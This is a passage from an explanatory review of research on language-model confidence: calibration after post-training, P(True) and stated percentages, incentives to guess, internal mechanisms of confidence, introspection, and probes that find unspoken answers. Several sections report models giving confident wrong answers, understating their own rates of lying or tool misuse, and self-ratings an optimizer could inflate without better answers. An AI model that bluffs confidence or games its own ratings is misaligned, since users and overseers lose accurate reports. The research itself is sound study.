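Developers usually follow the initial training on text with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model after such training, using human ratings of its replies, and its probabilities appeared badly calibrated. Dividing its raw scores by 2.5, a "temperature" adjustment, largely fixed this on three different tests. Applied to P(True), the same adjustment would give

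$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/2.5}},$$

which moves every rating towards 50% but leaves their order unchanged, so this repair doesn't improve the ranking.

The damage also appears in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on four-option exam questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's, increased the error by another 2.7 points.

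That comparison used the probability of each option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models to rate each option separately, in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". P(True) had a lower calibration error than stated percentages for every model, before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 70B in its chat format, the error was 0.11 with P(True) and 0.41 with stated percentages.

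Only one of the four options is right, so a model's ratings for them should add up to about 100%. When the models rated options as their own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. A total of 315% means an average rating of 79% for options that are right a quarter of the time. The ratings can all be high at once because each is given separately, unlike the options' probabilities, which must add up to 100%. An optimizer could therefore find a wrong answer that the model rates highly, even when the model also rates the right one highly.

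The chat template also labels who wrote each message, which complicates the claim that a model can't distinguish its own words from someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. The assistant label raised P(True) by 15.8 percentage points on average, stated percentages by 18.1 and verbal ratings by 26.8. For GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, the increases were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

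The models never chose most of these options, so the label alone seems to count as evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model may treat having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it. The wording may also have contributed, because one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer". Either way, a developer could raise a model's self-ratings considerably without making its answers any truer.

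These results concern calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could have measured within-question ranking from their ratings of all the options, but they didn't report it. If the assistant label raised every option's rating by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. The best evidence on ranking rival answers is still the voting experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which P(True) helped most.

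### Recent models and stated confidence

Companies often don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so most tests of the newest models rely on confidence stated as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875.

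Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The Brier score improves with knowledge as well as calibration, because a model that answers more questions correctly can safely state high confidence more often. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score even though it was underconfident on all four types of question.

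One type of question was meant to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually stated 25% confidence but picked the right option more often than that. Something in the options must have helped them choose, and their stated confidence did not reflect it. They may have recognized the kind of question and given the standard rating for it, in which case the rating had little to do with the answer they chose.

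Some recent models hardly vary their stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% for almost every answer. In one group of 123 such answers, it was 98.5% confident on average and right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test. Besides being poorly calibrated, scores like GPT-5.6 Sol's are too similar to one another to rank answers well.

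But a badly overconfident model can still rank its answers well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It then stated a probability of success for each one and tried to resolve them. After flawed and already solved questions were excluded, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%).

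The AUC was nonetheless 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The AUC is uncertain because there were only nine successes and some of the proofs shared a method. The model made its forecasts before it had an answer to rate, so they can show only whether it distinguishes problems it can solve from ones it can't. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often became confident after reducing a conjecture to a simpler problem that was itself unsolved.

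On tests of whether a text is faithful to its source, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that the verdicts of recent commercial models fit their stated confidence better than those of earlier ones. This is a weaker property than calibration, because a model can have it while being consistently wrong.

### Misconceptions and other confident errors

Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA only in some formats. Kadavath and colleagues found no decline with size when models could see the answer options before choosing, and their large models were well calibrated on the benchmark. Seeing the true answer next to the misconception may have helped.

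Recent models answer most questions in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correctly. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, and they averaged 87.2% accuracy. The questions have been public since 2021, so some of this improvement may come from their appearing in the training data. TruthfulQA is no longer good evidence that large models generally repeat common misconceptions, but it is still useful for studying the remaining errors.

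Şenol also tested whether self-assessment could prevent those errors. Before answering, the model listed the information it would need and rated its confidence in each item, and it declined to answer if the average was below 0.9. Wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions, from 13.1% when the model reasoned step by step and had to answer. But the model would have been right on about 69% of the questions it declined. It would have been wrong on the other 31%, more than twice the usual error rate, so the ratings did pick out riskier questions. Like P(IK), the ratings came before any answer, so they couldn't have helped the model choose between two answers.

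A model can be confidently wrong about something it knows, as well as about something it has learned wrongly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors of the first kind by taking trivia questions that passed the earlier six-attempt test of knowledge and asking them in new contexts. In one, a child wanted help with a big school project. In another, two students were taking a test they only needed to pass.

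They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and how much the answer's meaning varied across samples. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold. Post-training made this worse. About a fifth of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those by the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

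For the base Mistral model on one set of trivia questions, the confident errors in the two contexts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, so they were not just noise. Methods that withhold uncertain answers also missed many of these errors. *HACK* (2025), which continues this work, points out that other studies of confident errors may have included many cases where the model lacked the answer.

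Optimizing a self-rating would most need to fix these errors, since the right answer is available and the model confidently gives another. Raising likelihood or agreement would favour the wrong answer. P(True) might do better, but Simhi and colleagues did not ask the models to rate their answers, so their results show only that the model's certainty while answering is unreliable in these cases.

### Why models guess

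Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident errors to two stages of a model's development. The first is the initial training on text, which they analyse by comparing writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this test misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ of the statements, the share of errors in what the model writes satisfies

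$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration that training on text tends to keep small. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is small too, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

A model whose probabilities can't separate true statements from false ones must also write false ones, particularly about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. These errors come from ignorance, since the share of facts seen once is an estimate of how often the model will encounter facts it has never seen.

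Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, which is better than zero. If a wrong answer instead costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

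A one-point penalty for wrong answers sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and a three-point penalty sets it at 75%. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all the short factual questions in SimpleQA and gets over three-quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

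They also tested a simple safeguard that has a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree, using four leading models of late 2025. It reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when errors carried a one-point penalty, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

When the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the models abstained more as it rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a three-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. The models were poorly calibrated across questions, as shown by their decisions to answer rather than by stated percentages.

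The incentive argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated self-ratings. A model could make its best guess whenever the grading rewards it and still give that guess a low P(True), because accuracy-only grading doesn't reward a high rating. The models that answered too often despite the penalties may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have had reasonable estimates and not acted on them. Kalai and colleagues show that current benchmarks reward guessing, but they didn't train models under different grading rules, so they don't show how much of the guessing this reward causes.

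### The comparison with people

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that people and language models both tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones on the same task. They give an AUC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. They also find that measures based on token probabilities, in which they include P(True), generally separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence a model states in words.

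Steyvers and Peters also describe differences between people and models. For example, people are thought to form a separate assessment of their own thinking, which a model may not do unless asked.

Similar scores don't show that the confidence comes from a similar source. Finding the source requires misleading questions like Koriat's. Phalod takes a step toward this by comparing science questions with TruthfulQA, but warns that the two sets differ in many ways besides how misleading they are.

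A model that rates its answers inaccurately may still have information about whether they are correct. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the signal for the confidence the models state.

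## What a model's confidence is computed from

Kelley and Lindsay used word lists to find out what people's confidence depends on. Researchers studying a language model can change its internal activations as well as its input.

### Where stated confidence forms

A model might work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it might already have assessed its answer by then. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own short answer, a newline, and a request to pick one of ten confidence levels from "no chance" to "almost certain". The request comes after the newline, so it can't influence the activations there. If those activations affect the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before the request.

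Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model by adding a pattern of activity associated with high or low confidence. Steering at the newline moved the stated confidence in the expected direction, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the position where the model produces its rating also worked, but in later layers (30–35). Steering one token after the newline had no effect.

Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with an average over many answers, which removed the information identifying the answer. The model's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the newline alone recovered part of the original rating. To test whether the newline simply stores a copy of the answer, they also moved activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, although the text of the question and answer stayed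 the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had less effect.

Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Blocking the rating position's attention to the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. Information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the newline and from there to the rating. The newline can't be the only route, because most ratings didn't change. With a longer prompt, blocking the newline made no difference, perhaps because the tokens in between had already passed the information on.

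The stored assessment contains more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the newline explained 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Their result is consistent with that, but the extra variation could come from stored facts, a familiar subject, or an answer of the right type. The extra variation also didn't make stated confidence a better guide overall than token probability. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for token probability.

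### Doubt and correction

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked the same model whether each of its answers was correct, yes or no, and then asked it for the right answer. They measured the strength of the verdict as

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

which is P(True) on a different scale. A probe trained to predict the verdict from the newline's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with this difference. P(True) therefore seems to depend on an assessment that exists before the request for a rating, as stated confidence does.

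The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones it would endorse with an AUC of 0.74, while token probability did no better than chance (AUC 0.48). The model's verdicts therefore depended on more than token probability, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to optimize a self-rating.

When asked for the right answer, the model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. About a third of these changes produced the right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always wrote its most probable tokens, so random sampling can't explain the improvement. In some cases it must have had usable information about the right answer that it didn't express the first time.

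But the ratings did not identify those cases. Among the wrong answers that the model changed, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUCs of 0.52 and 0.53). A probe on the newline's activations did slightly better, at 0.61. A low rating can therefore indicate that an answer is doubtful, but not whether the model has a better one.

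Kumaran and colleagues also had another model generate wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, which were close to the right answer in meaning and type. It accepted 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. Its average stated confidence fell in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.12 to 0.06. This sense of "plausible" doesn't quite match any of the four set out earlier, though plausible answers probably also have more likely wording.

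All three kinds of wrong answer were for the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gradient. Ignorance still could, because Gemma gets about a quarter of these trivia questions wrong, and when it doesn't know the answer, it can rule out an absurd candidate but not a plausible one. The averages combine questions it knew with questions it didn't, so we can't tell from them how often a plausible answer misled it about something it knew.

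### Features for uncertainty and for error

The newline experiments show where an assessment is located but don't break it into parts. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Some features correspond to recognizable things, such as a topic or a name.

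Patel and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B thousands of four-option exam questions and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for the options,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one option, and highest if it spreads the probability evenly. Nobody asks the model whether its answer is true, so entropy isn't a self-rating.

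They then compared groups of questions. Among questions the model got right, 700 features were more active when it was uncertain. Among questions where it was confident, 255 were more active when it was wrong. Another 102 features met both conditions. To see what the features do, Patel and colleagues switched some of them off:

- Switching off a single uncertainty feature could cost up to 10 percentage points of accuracy.
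- Most of the error features had almost no effect on accuracy when switched off.
- Switching off 55 of the mixed features cut average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21, but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%.

In the last case the model became far more certain but hardly more accurate. Patel and colleagues had picked those 55 features because switching each one off reduced entropy without reducing accuracy. When they picked features only for reducing entropy, they got 86 features and about the same drop in entropy, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points because the model had concentrated its probability on wrong options. An objective that measures only the model's certainty would score these two interventions about the same.

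The finding about error features is less secure. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 may be flukes, and switching off a fluke would have no effect. Only 7.5% of the 255 kept their classification when the cutoff between confident and uncertain answers moved to the median. The result for the mixed features is stronger because it held on questions that weren't used to choose them, and similar effects appeared in Gemma 2 9B.

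### Familiar names

A model can also assess the subject of a question before it answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. One of the unknown-subject features responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

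These features affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-subject feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer with this feature strengthened. The effects were weaker in larger models.

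In 2025, Anthropic described similar work tracing features and the flow of information in its model Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people, and features for known names switched that refusal off. Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up. When they artificially activated a sense of familiarity, it gave plausible but false details.

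A model can falsely recognize a name without anyone interfering with it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person for 14–20% of invented names. Recognition also seems to develop earlier than knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that even small models can tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, while factual knowledge depends much more on size. A small model may therefore recognize a name but know little about the person.

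A model also can't catch a mistake about a subject it knows by recognizing the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained a Llama model to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. When the training errors didn't involve what the model associated with the subject, it refused 82% of new questions with that kind of error, but only 28% of questions where the error did involve those associations.

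The closest human experiment is Reder and Ritter's, in which familiar numbers led people to try recalling an answer they had never learned. In both cases, familiarity with part of the question encourages an attempt at an answer. But Ferrando and colleagues defined familiarity by whether the model could recall facts, not by how often the model had seen a name or how easily it processed the name. They also measured refusals rather than self-ratings, so their experiment doesn't show that a known name raises P(True). Even if a known name does raise P(True), it can't favour one answer about that person over another, though an answer that is itself familiar might get a higher P(True).

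Some evidence suggests that models don't simply prefer famous answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists. In every model setting, they made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, for example 8.2% instead of 13.5% for a GPT model. If fame were misleading them, they should have made more. Models can also invent answers about unfamiliar subjects. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a model asked which constellation contains the made-up object Bolo-03459 answered Scorpius. The paper's explanation is that for some kinds of question, a model can produce a suitable answer from a general pattern without any information about the subject.

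### Repetition and wording

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) was the first test of illusory truth in a language model. It used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. Repeating statements raised the model's truth ratings but not its ratings of how interesting or important the statements were. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether this holds for four newer models.

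The researchers told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Each of the 100 statements was repeated in some trials and new in others, so the comparison controls for content. The table shows how much repetition changed the average rating.

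| Rating | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

A full point on a seven-point scale is a large change for a statement that has only been repeated. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, as the illusory truth effect predicts. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, and importance most of all, so repetition may just have made it more favourable to them in general. The change in GPT-5-nano's truth ratings was too small to distinguish from zero. These results vary too much to assume that a given model has the human bias, and all four models are small.

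The model's result is also less comparable to the human effect than the design suggests. When people rate a repeated statement, they usually can no longer see the earlier copies, so researchers can attribute the effect to memory or to how easily the statement is processed. The model still had all five copies in its input when it gave its rating. It could have treated them as several users making the same claim, and raising the rating for that reason would be a response to weak evidence rather than an illusion. Either way, repetition in the input can raise a rating, which is a concern for the version of P(True) that first shows a model several of its own answers.

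Changes of wording can have large effects too. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had a model rewrite statements that a model then judged as truthful or deceptive. Rewriting lies to sound truthful lowered confidence by 45 points, and a plain paraphrase lowered it by 32. Rewriting true statements to sound deceptive lowered it by about one point. The model was judging whether a speaker was lying, so these numbers may not apply to factual questions. But a rating that changes this much under paraphrase can't depend only on what the statement claims.

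*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tests something closer to self-rating. Qwen3 8B answered factual questions, got 44.8% right, and then judged its own answers. It accepted 63% of them when it saw only the answer and 91% when it also saw its reasoning. Interrupting the reasoning with factual sentences lowered acceptance to between 61% and 86%, depending on where they were inserted. Stronger models judged the same answers differently. GPT-4o accepted about half with or without the reasoning, and DeepSeek V3.1 accepted fewer with it.

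The study attributes the drop to lost fluency, but the inserted sentences also made the reasoning less coherent, and a careful judge might mark it down for that. To isolate fluency, an experiment would have to change how probable the wording is without changing the meaning or the quality of the argument. None of these three does that, but they do show that an optimizer could raise some models' ratings through repetition, rephrasing or added reasoning, without finding a better answer.

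### Privileged access

The newline experiments show that a model's confidence depends on its own activations. Some researchers make the stronger claim that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning they can report things about themselves that an outsider with the same evidence could not work out. The main early support came from *Looking Inward* (2024), which trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

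*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models without special training which sentences were grammatical, then compared their replies with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models judge whether they had produced a text at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The models did no better than chance, and no better than models judging another model's text.

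The broadest test is *Strangers to Themselves* by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), which concerns behaviour rather than facts. It includes frontier models and uses nine evaluations, covering things like giving in to pushback, misusing tools and lying under pressure. The models predicted how often they would do these things in different situations. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

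But when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. It was higher still, at 0.35, for other models' answers about themselves. Asking a model about itself mainly added a bias, making its estimates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than its estimates for a generic agent. The models seem to have relied on a general theory of how AI systems behave.

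Training can improve a model's predictions about itself without giving it privileged access. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three families of models on questions about their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved, but tests across models didn't consistently show that privileged access was the reason. Without this training, even frontier models do poorly on some of these questions. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading addition to a maths problem would not change their answers, but it did in nine and ten out of ten attempts, respectively.

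Models sometimes detect changes to their internal activity. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that when researchers inserted the activity associated with a concept, models could sometimes notice the change and name the concept. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), stated confidence helped distinguish real interventions from sham ones in only two of eight models, and the better of the two had an AUC of just 0.65.

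P(True) doesn't need privileged access to work, because it rates a claim about the world. Privileged access would matter more for predicting which questions a model will get right, but even there it may add little. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of capability, models mostly agreed about which subjects were hard. The average performance of other models correlated with a model's own results at 0.83, compared with 0.43 for the model's own forecast.

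## Whether hidden states hold unspoken answers

A model that describes itself poorly can still hold good information about its answers. If a probe can pick out right answers that the model fails to give, the model has knowledge that a self-rating might bring out.

### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. They turned each question into two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and ran both through the model. From the activations, the probe estimates the probability that each text is true, $p^+$ for the "yes" text and $p^-$ for the "no" text. Training minimizes the average over questions of

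$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the other term penalizes outputs near 0.5. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text, and did the same for "no". Otherwise the probe could have minimized the formula by detecting which word came last.

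The formula contains no term for truth, and a probe that calls every true text false can do just as well. Burns and colleagues used the labels to choose between the probe and its reverse, keeping whichever was more accurate. Averaged over five models and ten tasks, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

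Another test gives better evidence of unspoken answers than this modest four-point gain. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which cut the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model didn't fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model.

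Common belief reverses under negation, just as truth does. If most people believe a claim, they disbelieve its opposite, so a probe for common belief would also satisfy the formula. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge.

### Probes compared with outputs

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used labeled statements, but only ones so simple that the models almost certainly knew whether they were true. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

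Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were detecting likely wording instead of truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. For negated vocabulary statements, the correlation between probability and truth was −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some data of this kind, so the truth probes must have used something else. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the probes could still have been detecting common belief, since all the statements were uncontroversial.

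Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on answers that models had written themselves. The probes performed considerably better when they read the activations at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, instead of at the end of the sentence. The table shows AUCs for two instruction-tuned models.

| Score | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
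|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely answer token | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer performs best in every column. The probe at the end of the question also beats P(True) in every column, but it reads the activations before the model has written an answer, so it can only be separating easy questions from hard ones.

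Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy improved on every task. It rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions, including those where the model mostly gave one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Some gain was likely in that group because the usual answer was wrong, so choosing a different one could not lower accuracy. Still, the probe had to rank the right answer above others to the same question.

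When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, it rarely beat token probability, except between tasks that needed similar skills. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported better transfer in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple statements about topics such as animals and cities, using Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on exam and trivia questions. The probes ranked exam answers better than probes trained on exam questions did. In a sample of trivia answers, 55.3% were right, compared with 64.1% of the four-fifths that the probe accepted.

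Bao and colleagues compared their probes with chance, not with token probability, so the two results are compatible. The trivia improvement could also come from rejecting answers to hard questions. Bao and colleagues' probes transferred better in more capable models. Probes trained on plain statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked for all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B.

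### Answers a model almost never gives

Gekhman and colleagues conducted the most careful search for unspoken answers, measuring knowledge by comparing rival answers to the same question. They chose four kinds of question whose answers are hard to guess: who someone is married to, who made a product, who wrote a book, and which record label represents a musician. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model. For 64% of questions, the correct answer in their database was not among the samples, so they added it. They used a larger model from another family to judge which answers were right.

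They then compared the probe with P(True) and two measures of the answer's likelihood. The probe ranked more right-wrong pairs correctly than any of these for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average score was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

P(True) was the best alternative to the probe in every case. Asking a model to judge an answer reveals some knowledge that doesn't appear in what it writes, which is encouraging for self-rating. The probe still has an advantage because it detects knowledge that P(True) misses.

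For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Luck can't explain many of these cases, since questions about marriages had more than 200 different candidate answers on average. The share was still 7.2% after excluding cases where the model had produced a correct answer in any wording or gave the database's answer a probability of at least 1%.

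Choosing the best-rated sample can't recover an answer that never appears among the samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each way of choosing an answer.

| Choice of answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's default answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
| Most likely sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
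| Probe's favourite sample | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Probe's favourite, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Perfect choice among samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Adding the answers missing from the samples helped much more than using the probe to choose among the sampled ones. Choosing among samples can't produce the missing answers, but steering or training the model might.

Gemma had the most hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues' measure, but choosing its top-ranked answer gained only one point over its default answers. The measure gives credit for every pair of answers ranked correctly, while choosing succeeds only if the top-ranked answer is right. The comparison also leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show how well choosing by self-rating would have worked.

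Reasoning provides evidence of unspoken answers without a probe. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–15% of the facts they hadn't stored. If thinking mostly helped models work out or guess answers, the two figures should have been closer, although models may also have less related information to work from when they haven't stored a fact.

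*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps partly because the extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content, and partly because related facts lead it to the answer. Invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

### Why probes and answers disagree

Some researchers have said a model is lying when it gives a wrong answer but a probe of its hidden states finds the right one. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now very old. Probes were more accurate than the models' outputs on all three sets of questions, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. But on two of the sets, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. More often, one of them was unsure, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration.

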